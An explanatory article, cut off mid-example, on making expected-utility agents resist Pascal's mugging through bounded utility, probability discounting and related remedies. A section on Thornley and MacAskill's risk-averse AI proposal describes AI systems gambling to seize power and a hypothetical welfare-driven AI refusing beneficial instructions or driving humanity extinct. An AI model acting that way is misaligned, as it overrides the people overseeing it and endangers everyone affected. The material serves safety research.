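# Making artificial agents resist Pascal's mugging: imprecise credences, bounded utility, probability discounting and leverage penalties

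## What Pascal's mugging is and how to test an agent for it

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger promises an agent an enormous benefit in exchange for something small, or threatens an enormous harm unless the agent hands it over. The agent is nearly certain that the stranger is lying. But if it follows the standard rule of decision theory and picks the option with the highest expected utility, it will comply when the stranger names a big enough number. Almost nobody thinks it should. The difficulty is to build an agent that refuses without making its other decisions worse.

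### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. A credence is the agent's degree of belief that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent lists the outcomes the option might have, multiplies the utility of each by its credence that the option would lead there, and adds up the products. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford thesis on this family of problems, writes the sum as

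EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

where X is the option, o runs over its possible outcomes, p(o) is the probability of each outcome under X, and u(o) is its utility. Suppose a ticket costs 1 unit of utility and has a one-in-five chance of returning 10. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the agent buys it.

The main case for the rule is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from four axioms about preference. Completeness says that the agent can rank any two prospects or count them as equal. Transitivity says that if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence says that its preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect at the same odds. Continuity says that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers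 Y to some other gamble between them. An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, so an agent that can't be described this way breaks at least one of them. The usual complaint against such agents is that a trader can money-pump them, leading them through a series of offers until they have given up something they could have kept and received nothing in return.

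### The mugging in its two versions

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use powers from outside our (simulated) world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large for any comparison to help.

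Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that gets its starting probabilities from Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. The agent bases a hypothesis's prior (its probability before any evidence) on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the prior. Magic powers from outside the universe need a long program, so the prior is tiny. But 3↑↑↑↑3 needs only a short one. A few more bits can multiply the number of victims by far more than the whole description lowers the probability, so the prior never falls fast enough to offset the stakes.

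*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a short dialogue with smaller numbers and a promise in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back double that amount tomorrow, then ten times. Pascal refuses. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, and Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. Then a promise of 2,000 times the contents should be a bargain, the mugger argues. Pascal reasonably replies that he would trust a promise of 20,000 livres much less than a promise of 100, since he doubts the mugger has 20,000 livres.

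The mugger then offers happy life instead, claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite quantity of it. Pascal values happy days linearly and without upper limit, so 2,000 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He is not risk-averse and does not discount for delay. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the chance that he has them and will also deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

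### The test case

Bostrom's figures provide a convenient test for any proposed agent. The agent loses 1 happy day by paying. The mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days, and the agent's credence that he will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶. The promise is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days in expectation, so paying has an expected value of +99 days and refusing has an expected value of 0. An agent's break-even probability is the credence above which it pays. For a plain maximiser whose utility is the number of happy days, this is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would still pay if its credence were fifty times lower.

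An old long-run argument for maximising expected utility does not justify accepting the mugger's offer. It holds that over many trials an agent's average gain will very probably come close to the expected value, so maximising is the best policy in the long run. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles the agent faces. An agent that accepts the test case every day for a million years gives up about 365 million days of happiness, and the chance that even one mugger ever delivers is roughly 1 in 27 million. Refusing almost certainly does better over that period, so by the long-run argument's own standard the agent should refuse.

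The mugger can also use a threat instead of a promise. He says that if the agent refuses to pay, it will suffer 10¹⁸ bad days, each as bad as a happy day is good. The agent's credence that he can and will do this is again 10⁻¹⁶, and paying is assumed to avert the harm. Refusing has an expected utility of −100 and paying has −1, so paying is again better by 99 days. Testing both versions is worthwhile because a designer can easily block one and leave the other open. For example, an agent whose utility is bounded above but not below is still vulnerable to threats.

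The agent's choice depends on the assumption that payment averts the harm. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that paying the stranger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, in which case the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky had anticipated this: an agent that actually calculates the two probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal, and at these stakes any difference outweighs everything else. In the threat twin, the agent pays whenever its credence in harm after refusal exceeds its credence in harm after payment by more than 10⁻¹⁸, and a gap that small is hard to rule out. But the objection raises some doubt about which credence is higher. Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance, and a third replied that someone who opens with an outrageous, self-serving claim may not be typical. The twin stipulates that payment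 averts the harm so that it tests the agent's decision rule, not its beliefs about the psychology of muggers.

### Raising the promise

Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests an obvious defence, which is to trust the mugger less as he promises more. Write N for the number of days promised and p(N) for the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver them. The offer is then worth N × p(N), before subtracting what the agent gives up. If the credence stays fixed at some p above zero, the mugger can succeed by promising more than 1/p days. The defence therefore works only if the credence falls faster than N grows. In the table, each agent starts from the test case, and the mugger then raises his promise.

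| Credence falls in proportion to | Value at N = 10¹⁸ | Value at N = 10²⁰ | Value at N = 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (it stays fixed) | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| the square root of N | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| N | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the square of N | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |

When the agent's credence falls with the square root of N, the offer still gets better as N grows, so a mugger who is refused can add zeros. When credence falls in proportion to 1/N, adding zeros gains him nothing, but this agent still pays because 100 days is more than 1. It would have needed a lower credence to start with to refuse. A bigger promise makes the offer worse only in the last row.

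Yudkowsky's simplicity prior belongs near the top of the table because, for numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3, the credence hardly falls while the stakes grow enormously. With infinitely many such hypotheses, the sum that defines expected utility may not converge. An agent that always pays when the promised payoff is large enough, however small its credence, accepts what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good.

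### What is not a mugging

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal's wager, which concerned belief in God and an infinite reward. Any positive credence times infinity is infinity, so a god who rewards belief and a god who rewards disbelief give the agent equal and opposite reasons, and a critic can argue that these cancel. In Bostrom's version of the mugging, Pascal tries a similar escape, saying that he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". When the stakes are finite, the products are ordinary numbers, so the agent can compare them and find that one is larger.

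Ordinary precautions against unlikely disasters differ from Pascal's mugging in both probability and evidence. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people insure against one-in-a-million risks and spend money to prevent them, and nobody accuses them of fanaticism. One in a million is ten billion times the credence in the test case. An insurer's estimate also usually rests on records of past losses, whereas the only evidence for the mugger's claim is that he made it. The forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, notes that writers sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, when a mugging also needs a very small probability.

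The border isn't sharp, though, and the problem can arise without a crook. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. In it, Pascal's friend Arnauld imagines donors who could buy nets that protect children from fever, with well-understood results. They fund a speculative machine instead, because a guessed probability times a vast benefit comes out higher. These donors are sincerely trying to do their best. The example matters for design because an agent that resists muggings by ignoring everything improbable would also cancel its insurance, while one that is willing to consider every long shot may decide to fund the machine.

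### Why the designer has to settle it in advance

People mostly laugh at the mugger and keep their money, even though they may not know which premise is wrong. Yudkowsky worried that a machine would lack this safeguard. He wrote that an AI is its code, and that a chip doesn't review the program it runs and correct the unreasonable parts. If the program is written to maximize expected utility, a philosopher who tries the mugging as a joke may get the AI to sacrifice anything it has, because even a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths outweighs any ordinary consideration.

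An agent need not care about happy days to be open to Pascal's mugging. If it wants paperclips without limit, a mugger can promise it paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the standard formal model, in which an agent facing any decision tree follows a strategy with at least as much expected utility as any other available, and notes that this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the same kind of agent from an engineering perspective. The agent has a model of how the world produces its observations and responds to its actions, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility.

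Present language-model agents don't fit that description very well. Nobody wrote a utility function into them, and the evidence on whether they behave as if they had one is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides the most favourable evidence, reporting that as models grow, the value they put on a lottery comes closer to the probability-weighted value of its outcomes. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares 20 models and divides them into reasoning models, which tend towards rational choice and ignore changes of framing, and conversational models, which are noticeably less rational. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that, in an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models from 2026, the models recommended the safer of two gambles and then put a higher price on the riskier one, a pair of answers that no single utility function produces.

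Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not affect how an agent behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then told each model that if its essay, abstract, report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard did improve the work.

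The experiment closest to a mugging uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but people will pay only a few dollars to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the game. Most made low finite bids, as people do, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the sampling setting. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the expected value $21, at least 25 of the 28 models bid in line with that value. So a model's caution in a famous paradox is weak evidence that it would refuse an unfamiliar offer with the probabilities written out.

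*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) concludes that language models fall short of maximising expected utility, but that the framework is still useful for describing their behaviour from outside. The comparison of remedies below therefore concerns agents that are designed to maximise expected utility, or whose behaviour is well described that way.

### Four remedies and four tests

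Every remedy changes some part of the sum Σ p(o) · u(o). Bounded utility gives u a ceiling and a floor, so that no promise or threat can count for more than a set amount. Probability discounting changes the p that the agent uses to make choices. The agent may still believe that the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, but it acts as if probabilities below some threshold were zero. A leverage penalty lowers the prior probability of a claim in proportion to how much the agent could affect if the claim were true. Imprecise credences replace the single p with a credal set, a collection of probability functions that together represent the agent's uncertainty, and add a rule for choosing when the functions disagree.

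Refusing in the test case is not enough, since an agent that never did anything would also refuse. Whether a designer would want the agent also depends on four other properties.

Exploitability is how much an outsider who knows the agent's design can take from it. In Russell's sequel, a gang of muggers looks for expected utility maximisers. They ask each victim for his utility function and his credence in their honesty, then make an offer that gives him slightly more expected utility than refusing. When Pascal hears that he'll lose his wallet again tomorrow, he is delighted, because he expects to gain utility from it. Money pumps are also a form of exploitation, and they can work on agents that no mugger could exploit.

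An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out the plan it preferred at the start. In Russell's example, Pascal can fail to do this. He expects to meet a mugger whose true chance of being honest is either 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, with equal odds, and he knows he is very bad at telling which. When planning ahead, he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose he then judges that the chance is 10⁻¹⁶, and the mugger offers him 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. The offer now seems worth 1.5 days, more than the 1 day he would give up. Under his plan, which uses the average, it is worth 0.75 days and he should refuse.

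Computational load is the work the agent must do to reach a decision. It depends on how many outcomes and hypotheses the agent has to consider, how many probability functions it has to check, and how precisely it has to estimate each number. Even a flawless rule is useless to an agent if it requires more computation than the agent can do.

Predictability is how well a designer who knows the agent's settings can say in advance what it will do, especially near its break-even probability. The plain maximiser in the test case pays if its credence is 10⁻¹⁶ and refuses if it is 10⁻¹⁹, and as Arnauld warns Pascal, such small probabilities are very hard to estimate reliably.

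## Bounding the utility function

The mugger's offer works on a plain maximiser because the agent values 10¹⁸ happy days 10¹⁸ times as much as one. An agent with a bounded utility function still maximises expected utility and doesn't change its credence in the mugger's claim, but the utility of the promised reward can't exceed a fixed ceiling, so a tiny credence makes its expected value tiny.

### Choosing a ceiling, a floor and a shape

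The designer has to pick the two limits and the curve that runs between them. The crudest curve is a straight line that goes flat at each end, so that every happy day counts for 1 until the total reaches a million, and later days count for nothing. An agent with this function resists the mugger, but it is also indifferent between a million happy days and a billion when it could have either for certain. A curve that approaches its limits without reaching them avoids this. One example is

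u(x) = Bx / (B + |x|)

where x is the number of happy days the agent gains (negative for bad days), B is the ceiling and −B is the floor. The curve always rises, so the agent still prefers more happy days to fewer when the outcomes are certain. Only its ranking of gambles changes.

Let B be 10⁶ days, or about 2,700 years. Everyday amounts hardly change: 100 days have a utility of 99.99, and 1,000 days have a utility of 999. But a million days have a utility of only 500,000, and the mugger's 10¹⁸ days have a utility of just under 1,000,000. In the test case, the promise is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ of a day and paying loses almost exactly 1 day, so the agent refuses. The mugger gains almost nothing by adding zeros, because his first offer was already close to the maximum utility. His threat fails in the same way, because the floor limits 10¹⁸ bad days to a utility of about −10⁶. Refusing then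 has an expected utility of −10⁻¹⁰, while paying has −1.

Doubling every utility leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so a bound is meaningful only relative to the value of smaller goods. Here, a bound of one million means a million times the value of one happy day to an agent that has gained nothing so far.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that paying costs c days, where c is small compared with B, and that the mugger promises N days. The agent stands to gain about u(N) and to lose about c, so it pays when its credence p makes p × u(N) larger than c. Putting in the formula for u gives the break-even probability:

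p* ≈ c / u(N) = c/N + c/B

The term c/N is the plain maximiser's break-even probability, and the mugger can push it towards zero by raising N. The bound adds the term c/B, which the mugger can't reduce by promising more. In the test case c/N is 10⁻¹⁸ and c/B is 10⁻⁶, so the agent refuses if its credence in the mugger's promise is below about one in a million.

Above that credence, the agent hands over its 1 day. If it thought the mugger had a 1 in 100,000 chance of delivering, for example, the promise would be worth 10 days to it. Kosonen points out that a bounded agent never escapes the mugging entirely, because even a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling is worth something. But the bound limits how much the agent would give up. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, this agent would give up at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a day, or about nine microseconds.

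An agent with a high credence that the mugger will deliver may give up a very large number of days. If the mugger demands c days and promises an unlimited reward, the exact break-even probability is c / (B + 2c), which is below one half however large c is. An agent that thinks the mugger is as likely as not to deliver will therefore stake any number of days, because the floor on utility limits how bad losing them can be.

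### A ceiling without a floor

Some bounded-looking functions have only one limit. A common choice in economics is

u(x) = B(1 − e^(−x/B))

Near zero, this function also gives each day a utility of about 1, and for gains it levels off at B. With B at 10⁶, the promise in the test case is again worth 10⁻¹⁰ of a day, so the agent refuses it. But for losses, the exponential term grows without limit, so each extra bad day counts for more than the one before. The utility of 10¹⁸ bad days is a negative number with more than 400 billion digits. Multiplying it by a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ removes only 16 of those digits, so the agent pays.

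The agent with the exponential function is much easier to threaten than the plain maximiser. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the plain maximiser gives up a day only if the mugger threatens more than 10¹⁶ bad days. The exponential agent gives up a day when threatened with about 23 million bad days, which is more than 400 million times fewer.

### Agents that consider every computable hypothesis

Even without a mugger, an agent may need a bounded utility function, because under a simplicity prior like Yudkowsky's, the sum that defines expected utility may otherwise fail to converge. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, for one broad class of agents, the sum never converges if the utility function is computable and unbounded.

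His agent faces an unknown function that takes one natural number and returns another. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output. It has already tried finitely many inputs. The theorem has three premises:

1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
2. Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, at least as large as some positive number that a computer could calculate from the hypothesis's program.
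3. The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value never drops below some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

Given these premises, the sum for the expected utility of every untried input does not converge. Any computable unbounded utility function satisfies the third premise, and a bounded one always gives a convergent sum. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

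The proof depends on how large a number a short program can output. Suppose all programs are listed in order, and let R(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on a fixed, untried input. No computable function F can stay above R everywhere. If one did, some program could find its own position m in the list and output F(m). R(m) would then be at least F(m), which contradicts the assumption. R therefore exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

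De Blanc then turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with all the results so far, and on any new input it returns an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. A computer can carry out this construction, so it can also calculate an upper bound on 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability. R exceeds every such bound infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger, in absolute value, than 1 divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the sum or subtracts at least 1 from it, so the sum does not converge.

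*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that alternate between acting and observing forever, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general agent. The agent's utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If, for any level of utility, a computer can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees more than that level, then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined or minus infinity, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined. This applies both to refusing all muggers and to paying them, so the agent has no way to compare the two policies.

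De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, but he lists others. The agent's utility could depend on the world instead of on its perceptions. He thinks that tying utility to perceptions may be the paper's most questionable assumption, since it resembles supposing that people care about perceiving their families and not about the families themselves. The utility function could also be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer hypotheses.

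Any agent that runs on a real computer considers fewer hypotheses, and with a finite list the sum always converges. But convergence doesn't make the agent refuse to pay. In the test case, paying has only two possible outcomes, and the plain maximiser's sum converges to +99 days. The theorems are therefore a strong reason to bound the utility function of an idealised agent that considers everything computable, but a weaker reason to do so for any agent a designer could build.

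### The bound in the standard axioms

A designer who justifies expected utility by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may already be committed to bounded utility. Kosonen sets out the argument, which rests on the Continuity axiom. If utility had no upper bound, a prospect could offer a 1/2 chance of a utility of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The agent prefers this prospect to one happy day, and prefers one happy day to nothing. Continuity then requires some gamble between the prospect and nothing to be worse than one happy day. But any chance of the prospect, even one in a trillion, has infinite expected utility, so no such gamble exists and Continuity is violated. A parallel argument shows that utility must also have a lower bound.

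The agent with B = 10⁶ avoids this problem. If the prizes are 2 happy days, 4 happy days and so on, it values the gamble at about 19 days, so it prefers one happy day to a 1-in-100 chance of playing.

The argument assumes that the agent ranks prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that ranks only prospects with finitely many outcomes can have unbounded utility without breaking any axiom. A designer could also give up Continuity, though Kosonen describes a money pump that works against some fanatical agents. Bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory for these reasons, and the serious objections to it come from ethics.

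### Better for no one and worse for someone

Near the ceiling, a bounded agent cares very little about additional good. With B at 10⁶, it prefers 100 million happy days for certain to a 99% chance of any larger number. Near the floor, it cares equally little about additional harm. Suppose a coin flip brings 10¹³ bad days on heads and nothing on tails. The agent would accept a hundred times as many bad days on heads in return for one happy day on tails. Kosonen gives similar examples, in which the possibility of one extra lollipop outweighs an equally likely possibility of a great many more unhappy lives.

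Kosonen's main result concerns an agent that chooses on behalf of a population. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. To combine it with a bound, the designer applies a bounded function such as u to that sum. Kosonen proves that the resulting agent violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall.

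For example, suppose the agent can accept a bet for Alice, who has 10 happy days. She gains 3 days if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. Alice cares only about her expected number of happy days, so the bet is worth 1 day to her. Whether or not the agent accepts, other people have a million happy days in total if the same coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. With B at 10⁶, the curve is only a quarter as steep at a million as it is near zero, so Alice's 3 extra days on heads add about 0.75 to the agent's utility, while her lost day on tails subtracts about 1. The expected change is ½ × 0.75 − ½ × 1 = −0.125, so the agent declines, which is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

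Making Alice somewhat risk-averse doesn't solve the problem. If the others had a billion happy days on heads, even a gain of 100,000 days for Alice would add only about 0.1. Kosonen's general proof uses a bet that is equally likely to add or remove a fixed amount of welfare. If the agent were willing to take this bet at every level of background welfare, each equal increase in welfare would have to add at least as much utility as the last, so utility could have no upper bound. If it were willing to refuse the bet at every level, utility could have no lower bound. An agent whose utility has both bounds must therefore prefer to take the bet at some background levels and to refuse it at others, even though Alice's own view of it stays the same.

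The result fits with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if each person's ranking and the overall ranking satisfy the standard axioms, and the overall ranking satisfies Ex Ante Pareto, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A bounded function of total welfare is not such a sum, so it must violate one of Harsanyi's premises.

The designer can reply that the axioms don't require an artificial agent's utility to measure total welfare. Kosonen's proof doesn't apply to an agent whose utility depends on, say, how many paperclips it makes. This seems a good reply for most agents with a limited task. It is much less convincing for an agent that divides a health budget, because Alice has a real complaint when that agent turns down her bet. Kosonen doesn't think the result favours probability discounting, the main rival remedy, because she argues that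 discounting violates Ex Ante Pareto too.

### How high to set the bound

The break-even formula implies that a designer who wants the agent to refuse to spend c on anything less likely than p* should set B to about c/p*. But the bound also limits what the agent will spend to prevent real disasters. The table uses the same curve with three bounds, and its last column gives the value of removing a one-in-a-billion risk of 10¹⁸ bad days.

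| B, in days | Break-even probability in the test case | Value of the mugger's promise, in days | Value of removing the risk, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 50 | 500,000,000 |

The agent with the lowest bound refuses the mugger but would not give up even two minutes to remove the risk. The agent with the highest bound takes the risk seriously but also pays the mugger. Kosonen also points out that very high bounds technically rule out fanaticism but still lead to choices that look fanatical. When the cost is 1 day, any bound between about 10⁹ and 10¹⁶ days passes both tests, so the designer has a wide range to choose from.

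The right bound also depends on whose days the agent counts. A human life lasts roughly 30,000 days, so a bound of 10⁶ is generous for an agent that serves one person. The world's eight billion people together live about 10¹² days every four months, so an agent that counted everyone's happy days with B at 10¹² would soon reach the part of the curve where more days add little utility. Its choices would then depend on how much good it thought the world already contained. The ceiling and the floor can also differ in size. A lower floor makes the agent more careful about disasters but also easier to threaten.

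### Proposals for real AI systems

The most developed recent proposal, *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill 2026), aims instead to guard against AI systems that turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend. Thornley and MacAskill argue that companies should train AI systems to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power. Such a system could prefer a modest, dependable payment for cooperating over the gamble of trying to seize everything, which a system that values each extra dollar equally might take.

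They recommend the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. This is a rescaled version of the exponential function with a ceiling and no floor, with B equal to 1/α. Their running example sets α at 0.01, so B is $100. Such a system would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of any sum at all. It would also resist most promise muggings because, however rich it was, it would pay a dollar only if its credence in the mugger's promise was about 1% or more.

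Thornley and MacAskill treat the choice of α much as a designer would treat the choice of B. If α is too high, the system would rather steal $10 with 99% probability than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A lower α raises the payment needed to secure its cooperation. At one in a million, the payment is about $3.94 million, which they think could still be affordable for a very capable system. They expect training to produce only a loose approximation to any such function.

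Some early evidence suggests that training can instil this kind of caution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it carries over to situations unlike those in training. Thornley, who worked on that paper, and MacAskill report that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which Thornley also worked on, uses the same function as a target, with α at 0.01. Its test offers models a cooperative option that is best for an agent with that function, alongside options that would suit an agent with too little or too much risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that hypothetical gambles of this kind are still very different from a real opportunity to seize power.

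The lack of a lower bound may not matter if the system cares only about its own wealth and its wealth can't fall below zero, but it does matter if the system wants resources for a purpose that can go very badly wrong. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule such futures out. They argue that paying the AI reduces the problem, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. If it is more than 90% sure of being able to do so, it will follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe up to about tenfold. But an instruction might multiply a very small initial risk by 1,000, and the AI would then need to be more than 99.9% sure. They advise companies not to combine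 this utility function with the goal of maximising welfare unless rules, laws and human instructions also constrain the AI.

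## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Under probability discounting, the agent treats every probability below some threshold as zero when it chooses, and its utilities stay the same. The mugger can't overcome this by promising more, because the agent multiplies whatever he promises by zero.

### Proposed thresholds

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who also introduced the St. Petersburg game. Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability should count for nothing, even if they add a great deal to the expectation. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends the same rule. Monton argues that agents who maximise expected utility in the St. Petersburg game and in Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for no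 good reason. He concludes that they should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the stakes.

In 2014, Nicholas Smith defended the weaker view that an agent may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to. Kosonen notes that Smith's threshold might not apply to gambles with only finitely many outcomes. The test case has two outcomes, so Smith's view may not help there.

Kosonen also lists thresholds that others have proposed. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within 24 hours, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

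An agent with any of these thresholds refuses in the test case. But Monton's threshold leaves little room for error, because an agent whose credence was five times higher could not ignore the promise. Buffon's is so high that the agent would also ignore one-in-a-million risks that people sensibly insure against. Monton thinks individuals can set their own thresholds. Kosonen finds this reasonable for a person's own preferences, but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects really are better.

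### The test case

Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁹. The agent's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is far below it, so the agent treats paying as a certain loss of 1 day and refuses. It would also refuse if the mugger promised 10¹⁰⁰ days. The threat fails too, because the agent treats the chance of 10¹⁸ bad days as zero.

If the agent's credence is 10⁻⁸ instead, the threshold has no effect. A promise of N days is worth 10⁻⁸ × N days, so the agent gives up its day when N exceeds 10⁸. Its break-even probability is the larger of the threshold and the plain maximiser's c/N.

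When a credence is above the threshold, nothing limits what the agent will give up. At a credence of 10⁻⁸, a promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth 10¹⁰ days to it, or about 27 million years. The bounded agent with B at 10⁶ would give up at most a hundredth of a day at that credence, or about 14 minutes.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

To make an agent ignore small probabilities, a programmer must specify which probabilities it checks. The simplest option is the probability of each outcome. The agent drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. Kosonen calls this naive discounting.

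Suppose a free lottery ticket pays $1,000,000 with a probability below the threshold and otherwise pays nothing. A naive discounter ignores the prize, so it is indifferent between having the ticket and not having it. This violates Statewise Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some state.

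An obvious fix is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Under lexical discounting, the agent first compares its options as a naive discounter would. If they tie, it compares their ordinary expected utilities, so it takes the free ticket. It still refuses the mugger, because accepting his offer would mean losing a day, so the options don't tie.

Lexical discounting violates Statewise Dominance in a less obvious case. In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 0.03, which is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The agent chooses between two prospects:

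| | State 1 (probability 0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays $90 more than A in state 2 and the same in every other state, so the agent should choose B. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both prospects, since the chance of winning it is only 0.01 with A and 0.02 with B. A then has a 0.5 chance of $10 out of a remaining probability of 0.99, so it is worth 0.5/0.99 × $10 ≈ $5.05. B has a 0.49 chance of $10 out of 0.98, so it is worth $5, and the agent chooses A.

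Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 makes B look worse because the agent counts the $10 prize but ignores the $100 one. The tie-breaker doesn't apply because the two values differ slightly.

### Ignoring unlikely states

The agent can avoid this mistake by ignoring the same states in both prospects. Under state discounting, it drops states 2 and 3. A and B give the same results in the remaining states, so they tie at 5 and the tie-breaker selects B.

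But the agent now has to decide what counts as a single state. One approach is to compare two options at a time and put possibilities in the same state if neither option's payoff differs between them. Kosonen shows that this can make the agent's preferences run in a circle. In her example, the threshold is 0.02, and a random number generator picks a whole number from 1 to 100:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
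|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, it treats numbers 1 and 2 as one state, because A pays $1,000 on both and B pays $10 on both. That state has a probability of 0.02, which is not below the threshold, so the agent counts it. It values A at 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 and B at $10, so it prefers A.

When the agent compares B with C, it treats number 1 as a separate state, because C pays $1,000 only on that number. This state has a probability of 0.01, so the agent ignores it. In the remaining state, B pays $10 and C pays $1, so the agent prefers B to C.

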